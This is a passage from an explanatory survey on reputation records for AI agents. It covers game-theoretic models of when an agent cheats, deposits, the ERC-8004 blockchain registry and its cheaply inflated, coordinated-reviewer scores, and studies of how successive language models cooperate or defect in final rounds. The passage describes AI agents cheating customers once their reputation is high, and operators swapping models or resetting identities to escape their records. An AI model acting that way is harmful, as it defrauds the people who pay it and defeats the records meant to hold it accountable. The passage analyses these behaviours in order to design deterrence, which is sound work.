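An agent with a modest reputation stays honest, while one that attracts more than about 0.45 cheats. A better reputation increases both the income that the agent would lose and the amount it could take. Here, each extra unit of volume adds 0.6 to the value of honesty and 0.7 to the value of cheating. In general, temptation rises with reputation if

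*θ*(1 − *δ*) > *f*,

and falls if the inequality is reversed. If *δ* were 0.95, an extra unit of volume would add 1.2 to the value of honesty, and the agent would be honest at every volume.

In this example, temptation rises with reputation when *δ* is below about 0.914, so even a small risk of losing the name can matter. Suppose the controller's patience alone gives a *δ* of 0.95, but the name has a 4 per cent chance of becoming worthless each round. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.96, or 0.912, which is low enough for temptation to rise with reputation. If only the model changes, and the controller keeps the name and its customers, the factor stays at 0.95.

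In the model, customers respond to ratings by a fixed formula and do not consider that a highly rated agent may be about to cheat. Real customers might entrust less to such an agent, or ask a third party to hold the payment until the work was done. If such precautions reduced the share that the agent could take from 0.7 to 0.5, honesty would be the better strategy at every volume in the example.

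*Tempting the Agent* also reports computer solutions of the full model, in which reputations can change faster. In these solutions, an agent would cheat in a smaller share of all combinations of level and maturity when the controller is more patient. The share is also generally smaller when an agent that cheats must restart under a new name than when it can keep the old one.

This seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick, who see new names as the problem. The difference arises because a cheat who keeps his name in this model may lose very little. If each round's ratings make up 10 per cent of the score, a cheat with a score of 0.9 still has 0.81 afterwards, and he loses no maturity. A controller who can either keep a name or replace it will choose the lighter penalty, so a registry has to make both penalties heavy.

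The simple formula closely matches the full solution when each round moves reputation about 0.1 per cent of the way from its old value to the new evidence. At 10 or 20 per cent, the formula is less accurate, and temptation no longer rises steadily with reputation.

### What a deposit adds and costs

Platforms can also require a deposit, or stake, which the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose an agent must deposit 10 per cent of its volume, and locking up the money costs it 3 per cent of the deposit each round. In the example with a *δ* of 0.9 and a volume of 0.9, the value of honesty falls from 0.54 to 0.51, while the value of cheating falls from 0.59 to 0.50. The agent now prefers honesty, and would at any volume.

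In this example, keeping an agent honest at the highest volume would take a deposit of about 61 per cent if the agent cared only about the current round, but about 8 per cent is enough because it also has future income to lose. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make it unprofitable to create many identities, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation, and say it does not change the other three features of agents. The example suggests that such regulation could be much lighter if it were combined with a reliable record.

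Deposits also impose a cost on honest agents, whose money is locked up in every round, whereas a cheat loses the deposit once. If locking up one unit costs *a* per round, the total cost to an honest agent is *a*/(1 − *δ*). When that total is more than 1, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, it still never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as honest trade remains profitable. Platforms can reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits or by accepting assets with few other uses.

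A larger deposit can also reduce the quality of honest agents' work, because it lowers the profit from the extra business that better work would bring. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. For agents that always stay honest, the best level of effort tends to fall as their ratings improve and rise as their records mature.

### Agent records on Ethereum

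The best-documented attempt to build a public record for AI agents uses Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard with three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description of its services. The reputation registry handles customer feedback. The validation registry records independent checks, for instance by validators who repeat the agent's work and have money at stake. The proposal leaves the rules for deposits and penalties to other systems.

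*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In the deployed version, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, much like the names in Kreps's model. Customers leave feedback as a number with labels to explain it. They can withdraw the feedback later, but it stays visible. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorized operators can leave a rating, without proving they have dealt with the agent.

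Xiong and colleagues studied the identity and feedback records on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Items of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
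| Share of rated agents with no feedback left once these reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The reviewers' accounts received their first money from the same source, which is a sign of coordination. This does not prove that one person controlled them, since strangers might use the same exchange. But in the largest groups, the reviewers also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

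Scores are easy to manipulate because the registry's built-in summary is a simple average and ratings have almost no limits. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The standard warns users to choose whose ratings to count, but the services meant to help them judge reviewers did not yet exist. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

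These findings show that customers should not rely on the scores, but not that an accurate record would fail to discipline agents, because there was hardly any accurate record to test. Agents also had little income to protect. Among those on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70. The researchers did not measure whether scores affected who got work. They recommend tying feedback to real payments, making it costlier to influence a score, and limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

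The registries have grown quickly since then. ASPERN, an online tracker, counted 941,317 registrations in October 2026, but only 22 per cent of them had a readable description. The validation registry, the part best suited to deposits, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May.

The standard also does little to prevent identity resets. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives a developer's first-hand account of registering one agent on three blockchains and ending up with three identities and three scores, with no proof on the blockchains that they belonged together. An owner could therefore abandon a bad record on one blockchain and keep a good one on another. Hu and colleagues add that an owner can change the model behind an identity and keep the identity's score. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity instead tie together the operator, the model or software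 version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

### Registries that record the operator or version

The Agent Name Service is a step in this direction. Each version of an agent gets its own name under an internet domain that the operator controls, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. Versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 of a travel agent, for example, would have different names under the same domain. Registrations go into a public log, and partners can check whether a name is still valid. The service does not rate agents, but others could use its names to keep an operator's record across upgrades and mark where each upgrade occurred. Operators might still change a model without registering a new version. The specification includes a document on integrity monitoring, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring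 Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026).

Agentic Resource Discovery, a proposed search system for agents and tools, also ties each entry to its publisher's domain. It is at an early stage. Lasn writes in *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider* that he published nine entries for his site and found in September 2026 that the registry he tried had not picked them up.

In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain account more tightly. If this worked, an operator could no longer swap the code unnoticed, which would answer part of Hu and colleagues' objection. So far they have tested how much computing the verification needs and simulated the accompanying reputation system.

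Most current practice is far less secure. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders, in which 46 per cent said they still identified agents by shared keys. These work like passwords, so anyone who steals one can pose as the agent and damage its record. In tests by the security company DataDome, about 80 per cent of websites let in agents using a false identity.

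## What a shared record must contain, and how much error it can bear

A registry must store the right facts about each act as well as tie it to the right agent. A list of what each agent did is the easiest record to collect, but cheating a partner and punishing a cheat can look the same in such a list. A shop that failed to deliver may have cheated its customer, or it may have refused to serve someone who hadn't paid.

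### A large population of strangers

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) asked what a record must contain when nobody expects to meet the same partner twice. In their model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once in each round. Partners see only each other's records. After each round, every player has the same chance of leaving, and newcomers with empty records replace those who leave.

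Clark and colleagues look for steady states, in which the share of players with each kind of record stays constant even as the players change. They allow for errors, where the keeper records the wrong act or a player does something he did not intend. They also require every player to strictly prefer the action his strategy prescribes. This rules out arrangements that depend on a player being exactly indifferent between actions, such as the coin toss in the chain game.

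A first-order record contains only a player's own acts, while a second-order record also shows what each partner did to that player in the same round. eBay's ratings are close to first-order, because they don't show how the seller's earlier customers behaved. Airbnb's users can also see the feedback a partner left about other people, which supplies some of this missing context.

With second-order records, nearly all players can cooperate nearly all the time if lives are long enough and errors are rare enough. This holds for all values of *g* and *l* in the prisoner's dilemma. Clark and colleagues prove a similar folk theorem for other games.

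### Working off a bad standing

Their proof uses a strategy in which every player starts in good standing. Two players in good standing cooperate with each other, and in every other match both players defect. A player stays in good standing as long as every round on his record is mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Any other recorded result puts him in bad standing until his record has *M* more rounds of mutual defection.

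The strategy works because nobody loses standing through mutual defection. A player who meets someone in bad standing expects him to defect and therefore defects too, at no risk to himself. The player in bad standing also prefers to defect, because cooperating would lose him *l* without shortening his penalty.

The penalty has to be long enough to deter cheats and short enough for the victims of errors to recover. Suppose that *g* and *l* are both 1, that 1 per cent of players leave each round, and that errors move 1 per cent of players in good standing into bad standing each round. If *M* is 1, a player who cheats gains 1 and loses slightly less than 1, so he is better off cheating. If *M* is 2, he loses about 1.9, so he is better off staying honest. About 98 per cent of players are then in good standing at any time.

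Under grim trigger, which never restores good standing, the share would be about 50 per cent. If players lived ten times as long, it would fall to 9 per cent because errors would have more time to accumulate, even though long lives usually help cooperation.

Clark and colleagues also describe a way to make grim trigger more tolerant of errors. Players can divide their history into separate threads and treat each as its own record. With 100 threads, a player's conduct today affects only his treatment 100 rounds from now, 200 rounds from now and so on. An error then ends cooperation in one of every hundred later rounds instead of all of them. In the example with longer lives, this would raise the share in good standing from 9 to 91 per cent.

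The penalty of *M* rounds also falls on victims, since a player who cooperates while his partner defects loses his own standing. The record cannot show whether the partner cheated him or whether he failed to punish an offender. The record's keeper could safely spare such players in the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants to cooperate with a partner who is about to defect, but not in games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

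The other weakness is that an offender might fake his penalty. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) examines rules that count a player's defections and restore his standing after enough of them. Under such rules, a player in bad standing gains by forging extra entries. An operator of AI agents could do something similar by registering a second agent and having the two defect against each other the required *M* times in a few seconds. A platform could prevent this by counting only rounds with partners it had chosen at random.

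### Why a list of past acts is often not enough

With a first-order record, a defection does the same damage to a player's record whoever his partner was. Let *P* be the value of that damage over the rest of his time in the game. He will cooperate with a cooperator only if *P* is greater than *g*, and he will defect against a defector only if *P* is less than *l*. Both conditions can hold only if *g* is less than *l*.

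If *g* is at least *l*, a player who is willing to cooperate with a cooperator is also willing to cooperate with a defector. So each player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. Nobody's conduct then depends on their partner's record, so a good record brings no benefit and all players defect. Clark and colleagues prove that constant defection is the only strict equilibrium in this case, even if the list goes back to a player's first round and contains no errors.

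Such payoffs are common. When a player cooperates by giving up a fixed amount to benefit the partner, the player loses the same amount whatever the partner does, so *g* equals *l*. The two-seat game, where both equal 1, is an example. Friedman and Resnick's players could cooperate with the same payoffs, but they could also look up what a player's earlier partners had done.

When *g* is less than *l*, the outcome depends on how large they are. To obtain their results for this case, Clark and colleagues also assumed that cooperation is sometimes recorded as defection, and that two partners never settle for one equilibrium of their match when both would prefer another.

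| Payoffs | Example | Cooperation with a first-order record |
|---|---|---|
| *g* at least *l* | *g* = 1, *l* = 1 | None |
| *g* less than *l* and less than 1 | *g* = 0.5, *l* = 0.8 | Nearly full |
| *g* at least 1, *l* greater than *g* but at most *g* + *g*² | *g* = 2, *l* = 5 | None |
| *g* at least 1, *l* greater than *g* + *g*² | *g* = 2, *l* = 7 | Nearly full |

The value 1 matters because of how defections spread. A player is deterred from cheating only if he loses at least *g* rounds of mutual cooperation for each recorded defection. But his partner also defects in each of those rounds, which puts a new defection on the partner's record. If *g* is 1 or more, every defection leads to at least one other, and a few errors can eventually destroy cooperation.

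Cooperation can return if some players cooperate with everyone, even with partners who are certain to defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. In their construction, a player becomes a supercooperator when another recorded defection would permanently end his good standing. He would rather lose *l* than let that happen, so he cooperates. This keeps a new defection out of the records, which slows the spread of defection.

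There must be neither too few supercooperators nor too many. A player who defected all his life would get 1 + *g* from each supercooperator and 0 from everyone else. The share of supercooperators, *s*, must therefore stay below 1/(1 + *g*), or lifelong defection would pay better than cooperation. If *g* is 2, *s* must be less than a third. Players' incentives and the need for a steady state lead to another condition,

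*p* + *s*(*l* − *g*) > *g*,

where *p* is the share of players who cooperate only with those who will cooperate with them. If *l* is 7, this requires *s* to be more than a quarter, which is possible. If *l* is 5, it requires more than a half, which is not.

This equilibrium is elaborate. Newcomers start by defecting for a while, and players must know exactly how close they are to the limit. A platform might program its agents to play this way, but a group of people would be unlikely to find it on their own.

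### Simpler remedies

The difficulty disappears if either partner can walk away from the deal, and doing so gives both less than mutual cooperation would. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperator, so the keeper need not treat walking away as an offence. Players can then avoid anyone whose list shows a defection without damaging their own records, and a first-order record is enough for any *g* and *l*.

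Researchers have long debated whether people maintain cooperation by punishing cheats or by avoiding them, and Clark and colleagues think their result favours avoidance. AI agents that choose their own suppliers can also avoid cheats. But avoidance doesn't help players who can't choose whom they deal with, such as members of the same committee.

Players who cannot leave might make a punishment recognizable by visibly giving something up. If *g* is 2 and *l* is 5, a player could defect and also destroy 3 units of his own payoff. He would never do this to a cooperator, since he would gain 2 and lose 3. Against a defector, he would lose only the 3 units, while cooperating would lose him 5. The keeper can therefore assume that any defection with this sacrifice was justified. This works whenever *g* is less than *l*.

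A list of one side's acts is also enough when only that side can cheat. When a customer pays Anthropic's shop in advance, only the shop can still break the agreement. Customers can keep paying as long as the shop's recorded failures stay below some limit. Many services that AI agents sell probably work this way, so ordinary ratings may be enough for them if the ratings are honest.

### Counting defections

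Many records contain even less than a list. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies records that only count how often a player has defected. Two partners cooperate if both counts are below a limit, *K*, and otherwise both defect. A player whose count reaches *K* stays in bad standing permanently.

In their numerical example, 20 per cent of players leave each round, and the record wrongly lists 2 per cent of cooperative acts as defections. The table shows the share of players who would be in good standing if everyone followed the rule, and the share under a second-order record that counts only betrayals.

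| Record | Betrayals or defections that end good standing | Share in good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | One | 93% |
| First-order | One | 25% |
| First-order | Two | 65% or 99% |

At the same error rate, moving from a second-order to a first-order record reduces the share from 93 to 25 per cent. The extra losses fall on honest players who spoiled their own records by punishing someone. Tolerating one defection raises the share, which settles at 99 per cent if the population starts with clean records and at 65 per cent if it starts with bad ones.

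More tolerance isn't always better. If *K* is too high, a newcomer can cheat many times before anyone holds it against him.

A player who is one defection short of the limit faces a further problem when he meets someone in bad standing. The rule tells him to defect, but this would end his own good standing. If a share *s* of the population is in good standing, he could otherwise expect about *s*/(1 − *s*) more rounds of cooperation before the next such meeting. He will defect only if *l* is greater than this, which requires

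*s* < *l*/(1 + *l*).

Clark and colleagues show that *s* must also be greater than *g*. As lives become long and errors rare, players can therefore sustain cooperation only if *g* is less than *l*/(1 + *l*), and even then cooperation is never complete. If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2.5, at most 71 per cent of players can be in good standing. With the same payoffs, nearly all players could cooperate if the record showed when each defection happened, because they could then use threads.

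### A one-bit label for players who move in turn

Second-order records work in the prisoner's dilemma because both partners choose at the same moment. If a player in bad standing could cooperate first, his partner's record would show mutual cooperation if the partner also cooperated, and a betrayal if he defected. The partner would therefore cooperate, and the offender would escape punishment. Clark and colleagues point out that when players can act early, neither type of record can sustain cooperation in a strict equilibrium. The record keeper would also have to take the partner's standing into account.

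The chain game, in which players always move in turn, needs the same remedy. Suppose a keeper gives each player a label, good or bad. The rule is to answer a player in good standing with A and one in bad standing with B. Only breaking this rule earns a bad label. If the keeper attaches the wrong label with probability *e*, a player can expect the following payoffs:

| Predecessor's label | Player follows the rule | Player breaks the rule |
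|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 − 35*e* | 30 + 40*e* |
| Bad | 70 − 40*e* | 15 + 35*e* |

After a good label, a player who follows the rule chooses A and gets 50 if his own label is correct or 15 if it is wrong. A player who breaks the rule chooses B and gets 30 if his label is correct or 70 if it is wrong. Following the rule is better as long as the error rate *e* is less than 20/75, or about 27 per cent. After a bad label, following the rule is better for any *e* up to 73 per cent, so players will still punish at error rates far above the point where they stop cooperating.

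When players could see only their predecessor's last choice, Bhaskar's result on short histories applied and cooperation collapsed. A single bit is enough here because it shows whether that choice was justified. But the keeper cannot work out whether a choice was justified from the choices of a player and his predecessor alone, because a second B in a row is a punishment and a third is an offence, as under the similar rule that two of Offerman and colleagues' subjects wrote. To judge a B, the keeper must know the predecessor's label, which depended on the label before it, and so on back to the start.

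The record keeper needs to store only each agent's latest label, but must observe every move. Clark and colleagues (2020) object to theories of standing for this reason, since many groups have nobody who could track standing. The objection is weaker for AI agents that trade on one platform, because the platform can keep the labels as agents join and leave.

Biologists and game theorists have studied such labels for decades to explain why people help strangers. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes eight well-known rules that sustain this kind of cooperation. Under all eight, a player earns a bad label for refusing to help someone in good standing, but not for refusing to help someone in bad standing, and an offender can recover by helping someone in good standing. Four of the rules also treat it as an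 offence for a player in good standing to help someone in bad standing.

People may not judge so consistently. Glynatsi and colleagues note mixed evidence on whether observers see justified punishment as justified. If customers write the ratings, some may mark a shop down for turning away a known cheat. The label would then work more like a first-order record.

### How errors spread

How often a record is wrong matters less than how players respond to the error. In the chain game under grim trigger, a record that is wrong in 1 per cent of rounds leaves a 37 per cent chance that cooperation lasts 100 rounds, and almost no chance that it lasts 1,000. With standing labels and the same error rate, 99 per cent of players choose A however long the chain is. If a player is wrongly labelled bad, the next player chooses B and is labelled good for doing so, and the player after that returns to A. Even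 if a quarter of all labels were wrong, players would average about 46, compared with 50 under perfect labels and 30 without cooperation.

This recovery depends on everyone seeing the same mistake. Suppose a successor misreads a good label as bad and chooses B, while the keeper still has the correct label. The keeper then treats the B as an offence and the next player also chooses B, so each error spoils two choices instead of one.

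The figure of 27 per cent also assumes that good and bad labels are equally likely to be wrong. If honest players wrongly get a bad label with probability *x*, and cheats wrongly get a good one with probability *y*, cooperation requires

35*x* + 40*y* < 20.

If cheats can buy a good label more than half the time, cooperation fails even if the record keeper never mislabels an honest player. A few cents usually bought a high score on the blockchain registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, so no standing rule could sustain cooperation there.

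Other games have similar limits. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that errors have the same effect as changing the payoffs from helping and the rule for assigning labels. In the simplest case, helping takes *c* from the giver and gives *b* to the receiver, and the keeper reverses a share *e* of all labels. Cooperation then requires *b*(1 − 2*e*) to be greater than *c*. If *b* is three times *c*, the share of wrong labels must be below a third.

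Errors do more harm in groups, where one bad label can affect everybody. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) supports a simple rule of withholding cooperation in a group if even one of the others has a bad label. If 5 per cent of players have bad labels, a player's four partners will all have good labels 81 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent do, that falls to 41 per cent. In the study, accidental defections and undeserved bad labels have similar effects on stability, and errors can cause good reputations to collapse across a population.

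### Who supplies the context

Players' reports of what happened work better for first-order records than for second-order ones. As Clark and colleagues observe, a player who reports only his partner's conduct has no reason to lie, because the report does not affect his own record. A second-order record needs an account of what both players did, so a player who has just cheated a cooperator has a reason to report that both defected, since that would leave him in good standing.

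Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could obtain truthful reports of this kind. A platform that handles payments and deliveries could log both sides of a transaction without asking anyone. Recording the quality of advice would be harder, because the platform would usually have to rely on what the parties said.

Players may also be able to erase entries, as when a restaurant pays a customer to withdraw a bad review. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* shows that very long-lived players almost never cooperate when they can do this. It also finds that erasure reverses the payoff condition for cooperation. When nobody can erase entries, a first-order record supports cooperation only if *g* is less than *l*. When players can erase them, cooperation that survives small private differences in payoffs requires *g* to be greater than *l* and players' lives to be of intermediate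 length.

A player who can erase bad entries never has to accept a worse record than he has now. Once he has the best possible record, he has nothing more to gain and always defects. Others must therefore be willing to reward him by cooperating with a known defector, while refusing to cooperate with players who have not yet earned it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* constructs an equilibrium in which seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, but only some of the time with one another. Juniors are willing to do this only if they give up less by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator, which is the condition that *g* is greater than *l*. If lives are too long, there are too many seniors for the privilege to be worth earning.

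### Forgetting and forgiveness

It may seem wise to let old entries lapse if errors can never be eliminated, and *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) gives this idea some support. In its model, members of two groups take turns, and each deals once with his predecessor and once with his successor, both from the other group. He knows only whether his predecessor's act towards him looked peaceful. A peaceful act sometimes looks hostile, but the reverse never happens. Each group also has some chance of being hostile by nature, and the other group cannot tell whether it is.

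A single misperception can start a feud in which every later act of hostility is real. Someone who sees hostility early on will conclude that the other group is probably hostile by nature. Later, the same hostility is weaker evidence of this, because a mistake has had more chances to start the feud. Eventually someone tries a peaceful act, and if the other group is peaceful too, the feud ends.

For example, suppose that mutual peace gives each side a payoff of 1, mutual hostility gives 0, and acting peacefully towards a hostile partner gives −1. Each group has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile by nature, and 5 per cent of peaceful acts look hostile. Someone who sees hostility in the first round puts the probability that the other group is hostile by nature at 83 per cent. By the seventh round, this has fallen to 45 per cent, low enough to risk peace. The cycle then starts again.

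In this example, making the signal five times as accurate hardly reduces conflict. If only 1 per cent of peaceful acts looked hostile, two peaceful groups would still see hostility in 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 18 per cent before. Each hostile signal would be stronger evidence of bad intent, so a feud could last until the thirtieth round.

Forgetting does not bring peace by itself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that a group that knew its own act had started the feud would end it at once. Limited memory keeps the feud going, and it ends because the members are aware of how little they know about its origin. These groups would be better off with a full record.

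Forgetting looks even worse in Li and Lukyanov's two-round model, in which anyone who cheats a cooperator gets a mark that their next partner can see. Suppose again that cheating brings a payoff of 1.5, and that 60 per cent of players are honest by nature. If a platform randomly clears up to 22 per cent of marks before the next meeting, all the other players still cooperate with unmarked partners in their first round. At 30 per cent, about three quarters of them do, and above 44 per cent none do. Li and Lukyanov explain that clearing marks makes cheating less risky and makes a clean record less informative, since more cheats have one.

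Their revised analysis also qualifies the finding that more honest players can mean less cooperation. Suppose 55 per cent of players are honest and cheating brings 3. The others may all cooperate when young or all defect, depending on what they expect of one another. The tipping point is an expectation that 45 per cent of the others will cooperate, and it falls to 6 per cent if 65 per cent of players are honest. This means less cooperation at the tipping point, but a population does not stay there, and a lower tipping point makes full cooperation easier to reach. Players might still switch to the bad equilibrium as honesty increases, as Li and Lukyanov pointed out in their October 2025 version, but greater honesty does not cause the switch.

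The models reach different conclusions about forgetting mainly because their players want different things. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players prefer to answer peace with peace, so they need only enough trust to try it. Li and Lukyanov's opportunists always gain by cheating in the current round, and only the fear of a mark restrains them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that if their own players faced a prisoner's dilemma, constant defection would be the only equilibrium. Marks in Li and Lukyanov's model are also never mistaken, so clearing them can only help cheats.

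When players face a prisoner's dilemma and records contain errors, some forgiveness is necessary, but it should come after the punishment. The penalty of *M* rounds works this way, and so does an arrangement by Bhaskar and Thomas, described by Clark and colleagues, in which lenders learn only whether a borrower has defaulted within a fixed number of recent rounds. If that number is large enough, borrowers repay when they can, and those who default through bad luck eventually get credit again.

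Hu and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's ratings whenever its model changes. This would end penalties too early, because an operator could escape one by upgrading the model. If the operator instead had to serve out the rest of the penalty with the new model, the penalty would still deter the operator, even if the new model would never have committed the offence.

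## Whether one model version's conduct predicts the next version's

A penalty that still applies to an operator after an upgrade can deter misconduct, but customers also want to know how the new model will treat them. The old model's record can help predict this only if successive versions behave alike, and how similarly they behave seems to depend on the developer.

### Cooperation in successive versions

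In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt stated the number of rounds and gave the full history. The choices were labelled with letters such as J and F so that no model could respond to the word "cooperate".

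The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the cooperation games their average rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how these rates changed between successive versions in the same product line.

| Older and newer version | Average cooperation | Cooperation after the partner cooperated |
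|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 70.4% → 71.5% | 90.4% → 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 28.5% → 56.8% | 54.0% → 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2% → 35.7% | 77.5% → 62.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3% → 38.5% | 67.2% → 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% → 6.3% | 62.9% → 10.5% |
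| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1% → 1.5% | 35.0% → 2.1% |
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 23.0% → 48.4% | 34.0% → 64.8% |

Nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move, while sixteen smaller ones also played one another. Each row compares two models from the same group, because rates from different groups are not strictly comparable.

Affonso concludes that OpenAI's models became less cooperative over time and Google's became more cooperative. But cooperation rose from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and fell from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, so a customer who used either trend to predict the next version could have been badly wrong. The paper's 33-fold fall for OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation still fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, a drastic change for anyone who upgraded.

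A customer who guessed that each new version would cooperate as often as the one before it would have been wrong by no more than 2 percentage points for the two Anthropic pairs, but by 22 points on average for the seven pairs from Google and OpenAI. For those seven, she would have done better to guess 39 per cent, the average of all 25 models, which would have been wrong by 16 points on average. Seven pairs are few, and the 39 per cent figure includes the models she was trying to predict. Still, an old version's record seems a poor basis for the starting belief in the updating formula unless the developer's versions have resembled one another before.

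Even the Anthropic result covers only the step from 4.5 to 4.6, and real upgrades can be larger. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5, it recommended Sonnet 5.5, which came out after Affonso's study, as the replacement. That upgrade skips two versions.

Versions with similar average cooperation can also differ in ways that matter to partners. People cooperate in about 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds when they know the game is ending. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 56.3 and 56.9 per cent, and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same overall average but cooperated in only 32.2 per cent of final rounds, down from 60.9 per cent in the ninth round. A customer who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen little change until the last round.

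Google's two Pro models show the reverse. Their average levels of cooperation differed by 20 points, but both cooperated until late in the game and never cooperated in the last round. A single score would have missed this shared pattern, so a useful record needs to show how a model behaved when it had no future dealings to protect.

Affonso thinks the Anthropic models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because if the second is right, a later version that reasons better might start cheating in the last round.

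### Forecasts and incentives

If versions differ, the old model's record no longer predicts the new model's conduct. But the record can still give the shop an incentive to behave well if the new model inherits the consequences of what the old one did.

Suppose a customer pays in advance every week at a shop run by an AI model. The shop earns 1 if it delivers and 2 if it keeps the money without delivering. After one failure, she stops paying for ten weeks. Paying is worth the risk to her only if the chance of delivery is at least two thirds. The current model has delivered in 98 of 100 weeks, and the operator will replace it after this week.

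If the new model has nothing in common with the old one, the old model's 98 deliveries are no evidence of how the new one will behave. If half of all such models would deliver with nothing at stake, the customer can forecast only a 50 per cent chance of delivery, which is too low for her to keep paying. But if the account and its record pass to the new model, a failure to deliver in any week, including the old model's last, gains the shop 1 and then costs it 10. An operator who cares about that income will make sure the goods arrive, so the customer can keep paying.

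Suppose the new model behaves exactly like the old one, but the operator opens a fresh account at each upgrade and customers treat it as a newcomer. Anyone who knew the two models behaved alike could predict the new one's conduct very well. Yet the operator loses nothing by telling the old model to keep the money in its last week.

| | The record passes to the new model | The operator starts a clean record |
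|---|---|---|
| **New model behaves like the old** | Forecast 98%, cheating costs 10 | Forecast 98%, cheating costs 0 |
| **New model is unrelated** | Forecast 50%, cheating costs 10 | Forecast 50%, cheating costs 0 |

Some models don't respond to incentives. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against a partner who copies the player's last move, a player who always defects gets 14 over ten rounds, while one who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32. GPT-5 Nano nevertheless defected almost all the time, whatever its partner's strategy. Affonso gave the models only the rules of the game, whereas an operator could also instruct a model to protect the shop's income. If that didn't work, the operator would need to choose another model.

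### Changes behind an unchanged name

Customers can weigh a new model's record sensibly only if they know the model has changed. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google announced that from 1 December 2026 it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models. An operator's software keeps working after the switch, even though it still requests the old model by name. The operator's customers may not have been told about the change, although the operator was.

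Other changes are deliberate, like the swap to a worse model that Hu and colleagues warned of. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) adds that an owner could keep the model but give it less rigorous instructions, or send clients' confidential files to a compromised server.

The registry standard, ERC-8004, gives notice of only some such changes. De Rossi and colleagues specify a public event whenever an owner changes the details stored on the blockchain, so Antoine goes too far in saying that the standard gives no notice. But the agent's main description may be on an ordinary website, where the owner can edit it without changing anything on the blockchain. The description lists the addresses at which others can reach the agent but has no standard field for the model, so an owner can put a different model behind the same address without changing any entry.

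### Notices, fingerprints and tests

One proposed remedy, Cyberpaisa's *ERC-8172*, is an optional addition to the registry that delays when a new link to an agent's description takes effect. The owner announces the new link publicly and can cancel it before the delay ends. Clients can use the delay to pause their orders or test the agent again.

The proposal sets no minimum delay. In Antoine's example the delay is about an hour, which is too short for most people to react unless software alerts them. An owner could set it to zero, although the registry would record that he had skipped it. The delay also covers only changes to the link, so it would not apply if a different model were put behind the same address. In March 2026 the proposal was still waiting for a final reviewer.

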